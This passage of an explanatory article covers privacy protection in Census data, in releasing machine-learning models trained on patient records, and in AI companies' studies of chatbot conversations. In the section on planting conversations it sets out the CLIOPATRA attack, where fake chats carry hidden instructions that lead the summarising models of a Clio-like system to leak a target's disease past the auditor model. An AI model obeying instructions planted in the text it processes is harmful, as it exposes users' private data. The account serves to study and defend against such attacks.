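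Whatever the officials' motives, not asking about race and ethnicity would leave the Bureau with no answers on them to protect, which the noise ban makes harder to do. The 2010 reconstruction exposed race and ethnicity most clearly, and without noise the Bureau has to publish them in much less detail. But not asking would lose far more information than suppressing some tables, because even researchers with access to the confidential records would have no census answers on race and ethnicity to study.

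### What has happened to the data

The Bureau of Economic Analysis applied the new policy within a week, to its June 10 figures on foreign investment. The Census Bureau has more to change. The table summarises its plans for several products, based on descriptions from the bureau and from Jarosz and colleagues.

| Product | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Most economic indicators | Little or none, because they already use suppression |
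| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Loses its noise protection; the Bureau is studying alternatives |
| Job and earnings statistics based on state records (LEHD) | Keep their noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it |
| Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates | No change expected |

Officials said at an August meeting that the order would not end any product, according to Hart. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on notes from the same meeting, reports that officials confirmed entire datasets would disappear. Both accounts could be right, since County Business Patterns could lose many of its local tables and still survive as a product.

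The first big disruption was to the American Community Survey. On August 4 the Census Bureau indefinitely postponed the survey's one-year estimates for 2025. It usually publishes one-year estimates in September, but it released these on October 29, according to its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026). The main tables still cover areas with at least 65,000 people, and a simpler set covers areas with at least 20,000, as the Census Bureau (2026) announced beforehand. It is unclear which tables, if any, the Bureau removed or made less detailed to comply with the order. Large areas are the easiest to protect, so this release is weak evidence of what will happen to small towns.

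The five-year estimates will be a better test, because they combine five years of answers to cover places of every size. The Bureau normally publishes them in December, but on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said that it was working towards a release in January 2027, without giving an exact date, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026). This file will combine four years of data protected under the old rules with one year protected under the new ones. The 2025 to 2029 file will be the first five-year file with no added noise. Until then, anyone comparing two files may have trouble telling a real change in a town from a change in how the Bureau protected the data.

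Bureau staff had planned to use noise again for the 2030 census. They now intend to release trial data in 2027 and use the public's comments to make decisions in 2028. The schedule set before the order already called for testing the final design in a 2028 dress rehearsal, so there will be little time to fix a method that fails. The Bureau's late switch to an untested method delayed the 2020 data, and replacing that method with another untested one could delay the 2030 data too.

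Officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise, in 1980, had less detail on race, no separate count of people of voting age, and block-level figures for only some areas. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the new data unusable. He has an interest in defending his method, but the 1980 file supports him at least on the loss of detail. A new administration could also revoke the order before 2030, so staff may have to design the census around a policy that is later dropped.

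### Whether the order separates policy from technique

Officials defend the ban as a policy choice. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) gives the most careful version of this argument, though it takes no position on whether the order should stand. On this view, accountable officials should decide how much risk is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up for protection, and statisticians should then find the method that meets those goals with the least damage. The earlier system also blurred the line between policy and technical decisions, because the Bureau's executives had presented their choice of epsilon as a largely technical matter.

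But the order specifies which methods statisticians must use for every product, instead of setting a limit on risk or a target for accuracy. The foundation's list leaves the choice of methods to the statisticians. At the August meeting, at least three speakers from the audience objected on these grounds.

Preferring accuracy doesn't settle which method to use. Suppose 100 villages each have two widowed residents. If the agency rounds each count to the nearest 5, it publishes 100 zeros, which add up to 0 instead of 200. If it adds Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1, each village's count has a typical error of 1.4, and the total has a typical error of about 14. Noise is more accurate here, both for each village and for the total. Probabilistic rounding would also give a total of 200 on average, but with a typical error of about 24. The agency could publish the total separately, but it can't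 foresee every group of villages that someone will want to add up.

Rounding does better in other cases. A count of 40 stays exactly 40, and no count is off by more than 2. The more accurate method therefore depends on the data and how people use them, and statisticians can measure this for each product. Before the order, a Bureau working group had begun to do this for the 2030 census. It judged ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, against seven principles, according to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. The group agreed that noise with a mathematical guarantee was the best way to protect total population counts.

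The department could reply that it defines accuracy as never publishing an altered number. The Data Foundation describes a coarsened figure as "true, just less detailed". That holds for a range such as "0 to 4", but a zero that stands for two people is true only if the table makes the rounding clear. Officials are entitled to care about this kind of truth even when it makes figures less useful, but they could have required every published figure to be true as labelled and left the methods to the Bureau. The order instead combines a legitimate policy with a technical decision that officials have not publicly justified.

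### What stands between the board and the department

The foundation concedes that the law is ambiguous about who should make that decision, because it gives the statistical agencies the job of determining appropriate methods. The Bureau's leaders have chosen to carry out the order, although the law might seem to give them grounds to resist, especially as the order's savings clause puts the law first. Neither the board nor DSEP is independent of the Bureau.

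The board can still refuse a table that would identify someone. If it does so firmly, the ban should lead to less detailed statistics rather than weaker confidentiality. Holding firm will be hard because the board may now have to refuse detailed tables that it could once have approved with added noise, while mapmakers, local governments and perhaps its own department press for publication. Beth Jarosz told NPR that people's privacy could be at risk if the Bureau kept publishing the same amount of data without its former tools.

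The order also requires the agency's director to work with the department's Office of the General Counsel to evaluate the laws that apply to each product before its release. The Data Foundation thinks much of the order's practical effect will depend on this step, particularly on whether lawyers review a product once or every time the Bureau updates it. Legal review could catch a release that breaks the law, but it could also let the department delay figures it dislikes or argue that a law requires less protection than the board thinks. Nobody has reported the department doing either so far, and Cook says that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 hasn't changed.

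Congress did plan a more open process. It told the White House budget office to write rules for judging how sensitive each data product is and for basing release decisions on public risk assessments. The office had not issued the rules by July 2026. Even if it does, they will come from an office whose director founded one of the groups that campaigned against adding noise.

Outsiders may get a better chance to check the Bureau's work in 2027. Jarosz and colleagues report that the trial data for the 2030 census will include a simulated version of the unprotected records. Users of the earlier trial files could compare them only with the swapped 2010 tables. With the simulated records, researchers should be able to measure how much each method reduces accuracy. They should also be able to try a reconstruction attack on the protected tables and check how many records they got right.

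## Releasing AI models trained on confidential data

Output checkers can do their job because tables and regressions are short enough to examine. Suppose the researcher who studied diabetes and work now wants to take out a model for clinics to use. She trained it on 50,000 patients' records to predict which people with diabetes will soon need hospital treatment. The model is a mathematical function with several million numerical settings, called weights, which software adjusted gradually during training until the function's predictions fitted the patients in the data.

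Many secure environments have had no procedure for handling requests to release a trained model. In interviews at twenty of them, cited in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing models. Some environments didn't allow machine learning at all because they were unsure how to handle it, according to *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the public summary of the British research project GRAIMATTER.

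### Why a checker can't read a model

*Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, explains why a model's weights are only superficially like the coefficients of a regression, which checkers normally release. In both cases, adding one patient changes all the numbers, so nobody can isolate her by subtraction. But a very large statistical model might have a hundred coefficients, which a person can read, while a machine learning model may have millions of weights in a file that only software can open.

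Some kinds of model also store training records outright. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, can make predictions about a new patient by comparing their record with those of earlier patients. It has to keep the earlier records to do this, so anyone who receives the model also receives them.

Other models can retain records in their weights. A model with enough weights can fit details of individual patients as well as the patterns they share, which is called memorisation. Suppose only one patient in the data is a 24-year-old on insulin with a rare kidney disease. The model may predict her hospital stay much more confidently than it would for a similar patient outside the training data. Someone who already knows these details about her could notice this and conclude that she was in the data, which is called membership inference. Her presence reveals little if the data cover everyone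 in the region, but a great deal if they cover only the patients of an HIV clinic. Membership inference can also be a first step towards learning something else about her.

The usual definitions of disclosure don't fit models well either. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions and may end with many small groups in which everyone had the same outcome. In a table, a checker would treat one such group as a possible group attribute disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues consider it unresolved whether any single group matters when a tree contains so many. Attackers have also reconstructed imperfect copies of training images. A poor copy of a scan might still show a tumour so unusual that someone involved in the patient's treatment would recognise it.

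### Handing over the weights or answering queries

The researcher could give the clinics the weights, or the secure environment could keep the model on its own server and let clinics query it. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, run unlimited queries and inspect the model's inner workings. If someone invents a better attack five years later, nobody can recall the copies. The operator of a hosted model can decide who uses it, watch for suspicious queries, retrain the model or shut it down. Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers secure access to health data, considers such hosting the most suitable option for models ready for real-world use.

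A query service has some of the weaknesses of TableBuilder and Diffix. Giving only a label, such as "high risk", instead of a precise probability makes membership inference harder but doesn't prevent it. Query limits usually apply to each account, and an attacker can open many accounts. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites a February 2026 report by Anthropic of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, an average of about 670 per account, which might not look unusual. The attackers wanted to imitate the models, but the same method could be used to extract information about training data. Closing the service doesn't retrieve the answers that attackers have already collected. Still, a query service is usually the better choice for patients' records, because the operator can limit the damage from a mistake.

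Releasing the weights also makes it harder to act on a patient's later request to erase her data. Retraining the model without her record removes her influence from the new version but not from the copies that clinics already have. Retraining can also expose other people. Carlini and colleagues removed the tenth of training records most vulnerable to membership inference and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe then became vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to other records becoming the most unusual once the first group is gone.

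### Checks before, during and after training

GRAIMATTER, an eight-month project that ended in 2022, carried out the first detailed review of how secure environments should handle requests to release AI models trained on confidential data. Its full report, *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022), argues that it is unreasonable to expect every facility to know all the risks of AI models, or to assume that researchers' training has covered them.

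The checks begin when the researcher applies to use the data. She should explain how she plans to release the model and who might use it later, because a query service needs different safeguards from a file of weights. GRAIMATTER suggests testing the model on data that wasn't used to train it. Staff should therefore set some patients' records aside at the start and never give them to her.

Software can prevent some mistakes during training. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free package from the team behind SACRO, the program that checks tables and regressions. The researcher uses modified versions of standard training tools, which warn her if she chooses settings that are likely to expose patients. By default, for example, a decision tree may create a group of only one patient. The facility can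 set a higher minimum, much like a threshold rule for tables, in a file that the researcher can't change. The package also uses differentially private training where it is available, and detects whether she has altered the settings without retraining the model.

When the researcher asks to release the model, the package runs attacks on it and writes a report for the checkers. One attack is a leading method of membership inference. Another simulates a worst case by assuming the attacker has more information than a real one would, because staff can't control which attacks people will invent after the release.

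A third test removes one detail from a patient's record and uses the model to guess it. A numerical guess counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, a margin that Smith and colleagues compare with those used in cell suppression. The package also guesses details about patients who weren't in the training data, and it reports a leak only if its guesses are more accurate for patients who were. This separates what the model reveals about patients in the training data from what it has learned about diabetes in general.

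GRAIMATTER found no pass mark that works for every model. Settings that looked safe with one dataset were sometimes very unsafe with another, so an expert has to run several tests and interpret the results together. This will make checking models more expensive than checking tables for the foreseeable future. A few simple checks help. For example, the model file should be far smaller than the training data, because otherwise it might contain a copy of the data.

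If the model fails, the researcher can retrain it with stronger protections and submit it again, or the facility can keep the model and answer queries to it. DARE UK, the programme that funded GRAIMATTER, says that some models might not be safe to release. GRAIMATTER left facilities to choose their own combination of controls. That was reasonable in 2022, when so little was known, but it means that one facility could release a model that another would refuse.

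### When European law treats a model as anonymous

In the European Union, the result of such a review also has legal consequences, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on how national regulators should apply the GDPR, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous (EDPB, 2024). It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training data, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice can't meet this standard.

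Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, argues that large language models don't store personal data at all. But the dispute over storage matters little in practice to a patient, who needs to know whether anyone can extract her data.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on July 7, 2026, make anonymity depend on who holds the data. If a hospital sends records to an independent research institute that has no way to identify the patients, the records can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. But if the institute is likely to pass them on to someone who may be able to identify the patients, they count as personal data for the institute too. Published weights can reach anyone, so an assessment of whether they are anonymous may have to consider investigative journalists and criminals as well as clinics.

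A controller, the organisation responsible for the data, can assess what each recipient is able to do. It can also take a simpler and more cautious approach and ignore the differences between recipients. Both approaches use the same three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match records in the data with information about the same person from elsewhere.
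- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data count as anonymous if they meet all three criteria, and need further analysis if they fail any of them. Most models contain no separate records to isolate or link, so the third criterion, whether someone can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person, matters most. A conclusion is specific and meaningful if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, and depends on their own data. To test whether it depends on their data, the EDPB suggests producing the model twice, with and without that person's record. If both versions support the same conclusion, it comes from general patterns. The reconstruction study of the 2010 census defined a breach in much the same way.

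A successful attack on a single person can be enough to make a whole dataset personal data, but only if the attacker knows it has worked. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right, but this doesn't violate the third criterion because they can't tell which one.

A Swedish case shows that disclosure risk can depend heavily on who receives the model. Two healthcare providers planned to train a model together without exchanging patient records. Sweden's data protection authority couldn't rule out that each would gain access to personal data held by the other, because each would have the joint model and could use its own records to help attack it.

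This approach works best when the recipients are few and known. A controller that publishes a model's weights would have to predict what anyone might be able to do with them for as long as copies exist. The EDPB says that anonymous data become personal again if better attacks make identification likely enough, and that AI agents will probably make such attacks easier. Copies already released would remain after the legal status changed.

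### What a failed attack shows

The EDPB asks controllers to document their tests but doesn't explain how to design them or how far to trust the results. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, by Rickard Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE, addresses this gap. It distinguishes formal, empirical and indirect evidence. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, that holds against any attack. Empirical evidence comes from attacking the model. Indirect evidence, such as the number of weights and training records, supports a judgement without measuring the risk. Ordinary output checkers already rely on indirect evidence, and it may be enough for a regression with a handful of coefficients and several thousand patients, but it is much less convincing for a model with millions of weights.

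Testing a model with attacks gives stronger evidence when an attack succeeds than when it fails. A successful attack shows that the model leaks, unless the result was due to chance or a biased test. A failed attack may mean that the model is safe, or that the attack was too weak or the test covered too few people.

Brännvall and colleagues illustrate this with a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Suppose staff use it on 1,000 of the patients whose records trained the diabetes model. Even if the model reveals nothing, the test will flag one patient on average. It will flag three or more 8% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time. Statisticians usually count a result as evidence only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so staff need at least four flags before they can say that the model leaks.

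Now suppose that the model does expose some patients, and that the attack flags every one of them. False flags can still bring the total up to four, so the test has some chance of detecting even a single exposed patient:

| Patients exposed | Chance of at least four flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

The test would therefore fail more than a third of the time to flag a model that exposes three people, although European law requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone. Real attacks are also less sensitive. If the attack catches half of the exposed patients, the model has to expose 12 before the test has a 95% chance of detecting the leak. If it catches one in ten, that number rises to 67. A larger test can detect a leak that affects a smaller share of patients, but it also produces more false flags, so the number of exposed people it can miss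 goes up.

Staff can't know how sensitive an attack is unless they try it on cases with a known answer. They can, for example, add artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and see how many the attack finds. If it misses the canaries, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that the model doesn't leak their data. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods this way first, then report the smallest leak they could have detected and how uncertain the result is. Other fields already work like this. For example, EU rules on residues in food-producing animals allow a screening method to wrongly pass at most 5% of samples that break the limit.

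The proposal is sensible, but real patients may not be as easy to find as the canaries. Validation also can't measure how well a future attack will work.

### What attacks on models have found

Average results can hide the risk to the most exposed people. In a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues, when an attack was allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of other records, it identified only 4% of the training records overall but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. A facility that reported only the average could describe this model as fairly safe. For that reason, GRAIMATTER advises against relying on averages alone, and Brännvall and colleagues want separate results for the most vulnerable people.

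Large language models are harder to test. Duan and colleagues tried five fairly simple membership attacks on the general text used to train such models, and in most settings the attacks did little better than guessing. This is only mildly reassuring, because stronger attacks require training many comparison models, which is often too expensive at this scale. Some reported successes are also doubtful. Das and colleagues examined eight published collections of texts used to test such attacks and could tell which texts had been in the training data more accurately than the attacks could, without looking at the model. The texts used in training evidently differed from the others in other ways. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which records to train on, which is easy to arrange in a secure environment.

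A secure environment is more likely to receive requests for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller set of specialised records. Mattern and colleagues used a comparison model to attack a fine-tuned language model. When the comparison model was trained on data from the same source as the fine-tuning data, the attack identified 18.9% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. When it was trained on similar data from another source, the attack identified only 4.9%. A tester who tried only the weaker attack would have seriously underestimated the risk.

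An attacker may also be able to make a model reproduce its training data, which is called extraction. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that this was possible with a language model, and Nasr and colleagues did the same with commercial models in 2023. The EDPB cites both studies and warns that ordinary users may come across personal data by accident. A membership test doesn't cover extraction, so a facility releasing a language model needs to test for both.

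Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Jebreel and colleagues list five conditions that a membership attack must meet to be a real threat, including that it work on a model that doesn't fit its training data too closely and that it identify people with almost no false positives. None of the attacks they reviewed met all five. This finding is a good argument against treating every model as a copy of its training data, but it is less help to a facility that has to protect its most unusual patient. Most of these experiments used older models, so they provide little evidence about how much the largest models of 2026 retain.

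### Training with a mathematical limit

Differentially private training doesn't depend on guessing which attacks will appear, so it suits weights that nobody can withdraw after release. At each step, the software limits how much any one record can change the weights and then adds random noise. As with the census tables, the privacy losses add up, and their sum is the total epsilon for the finished model.

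The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on epsilon. The US standards agency NIST considers values below 1 reasonable and notes that many systems use values between 1 and 20, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. At the upper end of that range, the guarantee doesn't always provide meaningful protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient was in the training data. The model can raise this to at most 2.7% if epsilon is 1, but to as much as 97% if epsilon is 8. Many guarantees also allow a very small probability, called delta, that the limit doesn't hold.

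The same epsilon can also give different protection depending on whether it applies to each patient or each hospital visit. If it applies to each visit, someone with ten visits may have only the protection of an epsilon ten times as large. The guarantee covers only the data used in that round of training. If the researcher fine-tuned an existing model, the guarantee for her patients does not protect people whose data the original model had memorised.

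The noise added to protect privacy makes the model less accurate, and a strict limit on privacy loss often makes a large model's predictions too imprecise to be useful. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that models usually reach acceptable accuracy only when epsilon, the limit on privacy loss, is so large that the guarantee means little. The Census Bureau had a similar problem with its epsilon of 19.61.

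However, a large epsilon may overstate the danger. The usual calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, while the clinics would see only the final version. Staff can measure the trained model's minimum leakage by testing it with canaries. The true leakage lies between that minimum and the guaranteed limit. If the test finds more leakage than the guarantee allows, the software or the calculation contains an error.

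Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how small epsilon must be, and the EDPB's draft guidelines don't mention differential privacy. Until a regulator sets a value, a facility has to choose its own and defend it. For the diabetes model, it could reasonably start with a query service for a few known clinics. It should release the weights only if the researcher can retrain the model with a small epsilon per patient and the retrained model still predicts hospital stays well enough to be useful.

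## What AI companies publish about their users' conversations

More than a billion people use AI chatbots every month, and many discuss their health, their debts or their employer's plans. The companies that run the chatbots publish studies of what people use them for, so they produce statistics from confidential records, as a census bureau does. Chats are harder to work with than census forms because a person or program has to read a chat before anyone can count it, whereas an agency can directly count the answers to a form's fixed questions.

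Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. In it, language models read users' chats so that staff can study usage without looking at the chats themselves (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

### From a private chat to a published description

Suppose the doctor in the invented village asks Claude to help her write to her creditors, and mentions her name, her village and how much she owes. A small language model, instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details, first summarises the chat in a sentence or two. The summary might be "The user asked for help with a letter requesting more time to repay a debt." Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. The doctor's summary would probably be grouped with others about debt letters.

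Next, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person could have written every chat in a cluster. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to leave out anything private. Finally, a model audits each description and rates it from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (could identify nobody). Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2. Anthropic accepts a rating of 3, which means that the details narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

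| Step | What protects the user | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise each chat | A model leaves out identifying details | Automated judgement |
| Group similar summaries | Nothing directly, but this step decides whose chats appear together | None |
| Drop small clusters | Minimum numbers of conversations and accounts | Rule of thumb |
| Describe each cluster | A model leaves out private information | Automated judgement |
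| Audit the descriptions | A model rates them against a fixed cut-off | Automated judgement |

Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the layers make different mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that failures might be correlated. Three of the four layers are language models with similar instructions about what counts as private, so a detail that one wrongly treats as harmless may well get past the other two.

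### Anthropic's tests

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor rate material from 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw chats and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions got a 5, and the rest got a 4.

They also tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, after adding invented private information to 630 of them. It classified 98% correctly. Few facilities that check researchers' results by hand have tested their checkers against known answers.

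The evidence is limited. If the 5,000 conversations formed clusters of 100, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating Clio's costs, there would have been only 50 descriptions. Finding no problems in 50 descriptions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The unsafe test examples contained details such as names, addresses and financial information. An auditor that catches these could still pass a description that identifies someone through a combination of ordinary facts.

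In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot that let outsiders use the system. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the groups received only cluster descriptions and counts, and staff read every description before the groups saw it. Staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including some that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

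Anthropic then gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

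Some of the risks that Anthropic lists also arise in statistical tables. In one of its examples, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so a reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. A statistical agency would normally hide a second figure to prevent this subtraction. Anthropic leaves the figures in unless they would reveal something about an identifiable person or organisation. This approach is more defensible here than in a table of breweries, because each study uses a new random sample and outsiders usually can't know whose conversations are in it. The sampling also makes it hard to learn about someone by comparing studies.

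The system's privacy protections also make its errors harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that a badly worded question can put chats into misleading categories, and nobody can check by reading them. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude data. Anthropic also warns that Claude tends to overstate problems, so that ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Unlike the researchers who found the wrong ages in the Census Bureau's microdata, users of the Claude data have no second source to compare it with.

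### Planting conversations

A minimum count relies on the people in a group being real and not working together, but on a chatbot, one attacker can create enough fake users to reach the minimum.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used this in *CLIOPATRA* to attack a copy of Clio they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a particular person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to know which disease that person discussed with the chatbot. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the models that process them. If Clio groups the target's conversation with the planted ones, the cluster reaches the minimum size with only one real person in it. The instructions can then cause the published description to include the disease.

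The researchers wrote 100 artificial medical chats as targets and mixed them with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 of the 100 targets. A language model given only the age, sex and symptom guessed correctly for 22. Some of the 39 were also guesses, because the attacker guessed when the descriptions revealed nothing. A simpler version of the attack answered only when a description revealed the disease. It gave 17 answers, all correct. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from this simpler version on a different family of models, for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions.

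The attack becomes much less effective as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's partners studied about 250,000 each. The experiment also guaranteed that the target's chat was in the data, but a real study's random sample would probably miss it. The chance of exposing any particular Claude user this way is therefore far below 39%. But when the attack does give an answer, the attacker can trust it, and an agency would not knowingly publish a table that reliably exposed 2% of the people someone looked for.

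More worryingly, the auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack extracted the disease, across four families of models. It gave more than half of them the top rating, on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that age and sex were common demographic information. The 98% score is therefore a poor measure of the risk of identification through combinations of ordinary details. A human reviewer might not do better, because another version of the attack hid the disease in a harmless-looking description and, with Claude models, worked almost as often.

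Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and restricted access. Its August appendix says that planting conversations is possible but would take effort "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know the research question or when to plant the chats, and the chats would then have to get through random sampling, the minimum counts and two kinds of review.

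Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's details in advance. Anthropic considered planted conversations and a malicious researcher, but only separately. The need for many fake conversations is not a reliable barrier either, because Anthropic itself has reported huge campaigns by fraudulent accounts. Kairouz has an interest in the outcome because he works at Google and helped design a rival system, but the objection is sound. Anthropic could test the objection by letting an outside team plant artificial targets and attackers in a real run, then checking whether any of the targets' secrets appeared in the descriptions.

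### Fixed categories instead of free text

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used a more restrictive design. The researchers did not read users' messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Software removed personal details, and models then sorted the messages into categories chosen beforehand. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

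With fixed categories, no model writes a sentence that could mention someone's illness. The output is an ordinary table, so decades of experience with tables apply to it. But the researchers can find only the uses they thought to list, whereas Clio can discover new ones. Annamalai and colleagues think that fake users could also fill up OpenAI's groups of 100, and that rare combinations of categories could single people out, but they haven't tested this.

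Annamalai and colleagues describe Microsoft's system for studying health conversations as very similar to Anthropic's Clio, because in both, models summarise the chats, group them and name the groups. Google's ATLAS, which covers 15 million interactions, removes personal details and then uses models to assign categories. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the OpenAI, Microsoft and Google privacy analyses don't mention planted conversations or hidden instructions.

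### Summaries with a mathematical limit

Google researchers have also built an alternative based on differential privacy, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), in which the model that writes the cluster descriptions has no access to the conversations. The software adds noise when it groups conversations into clusters and again when it counts each cluster's members, and it drops clusters that seem too small. A model then assigns each sampled conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description.

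Hidden instructions can still affect which keywords one chat gets, but they can't put the doctor's debts into a description. The guarantee holds whatever the last model writes, because that model receives only protected results.

Strengthening the guarantee makes Urania miss more topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats, then counted how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. Without noise, it found 91%. With a total epsilon of 17, counting every step, it found 72%. This fell to 46% at an epsilon of 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but small ones are the most likely to, just as noise in the census did the most damage to figures for small groups.

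When language models compared the two systems' summaries of individual chats, they chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because a judge that sees only one chat can't detect that a whole topic is missing, and both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately. *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as one of five baselines for a newer method.

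Even a weak privacy guarantee makes an attacker's answers less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania set to an epsilon of 25, only 48% of the extracted diseases were correct with Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, which would mislead honest readers too.

Google has since used Urania on real users' data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had generated or edited images. They published results for about 800 clusters and left out any with fewer than 50 conversations. The study's total epsilon is at most 0.04, which would let an attacker's certainty about a single conversation rise from 50% to 51%. By comparison, the final settings for the 2020 redistricting file had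 an epsilon of 19.61.

Random sampling probably accounts for much of the difference. If a conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of entering the sample, an analysis with an epsilon of 3.7 has an epsilon of about 0.04 for an attacker who doesn't know whether the conversation was chosen. A census can't sample because it has to count everyone. Companies have so many conversations that they can ignore most of them and still get useful percentages. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could report, for example, that nearly 80% of the chats about social media trends involved pictures of people, but the noise was too large for precise comparisons of the wording people used.

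The limit applies to each conversation, not to each user. For someone with 100 image conversations, the combined limit could reach 4, which in theory would let an attacker go from 50% to 98% certainty. Liu and colleagues call protection for whole users an important open problem.

### Publishing whole interviews

The 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 are closer to microdata than to a table. Anyone could download the transcripts, whereas Anthropic's research partners in 2026 never saw any chats.

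Redaction removed direct identifiers but left people's descriptions of their projects, methods and tools. The scientists had often published the same details under their own names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports six confirmed matches among the scientists, the same number as Li. Neither team disclosed the identities, so the matches could involve anywhere from six to twelve scientists. A match links a researcher's name to their informal remarks about how they use AI. Li also found that the safeguards in commercial AI models did not prevent the matching, because each step can look like ordinary research.

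Anthropic could have redacted more, but an interview about someone's work is of little use with the work redacted. It could instead restrict access to the interviews to approved researchers, as the Census Bureau did with the teenagers' survey answers, especially as participants may not realise how easily an AI agent can identify them.

For interview sessions completed after March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may share participants' data with outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices participants make during the session. It may also combine their answers with summaries of their Claude usage, and analyse several interviews with the same person together. Each link would make a released transcript easier to match to the participant, so participants need to know about these links when they choose what to allow.

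### Who decides what to release

The Societal Impacts team, which ran Anthropic's pilot and wanted the studies to succeed, made the final decision about what to share after the legal and privacy teams reviewed the studies. The Census Bureau's review board is also internal, but it can refuse to let a division publish.

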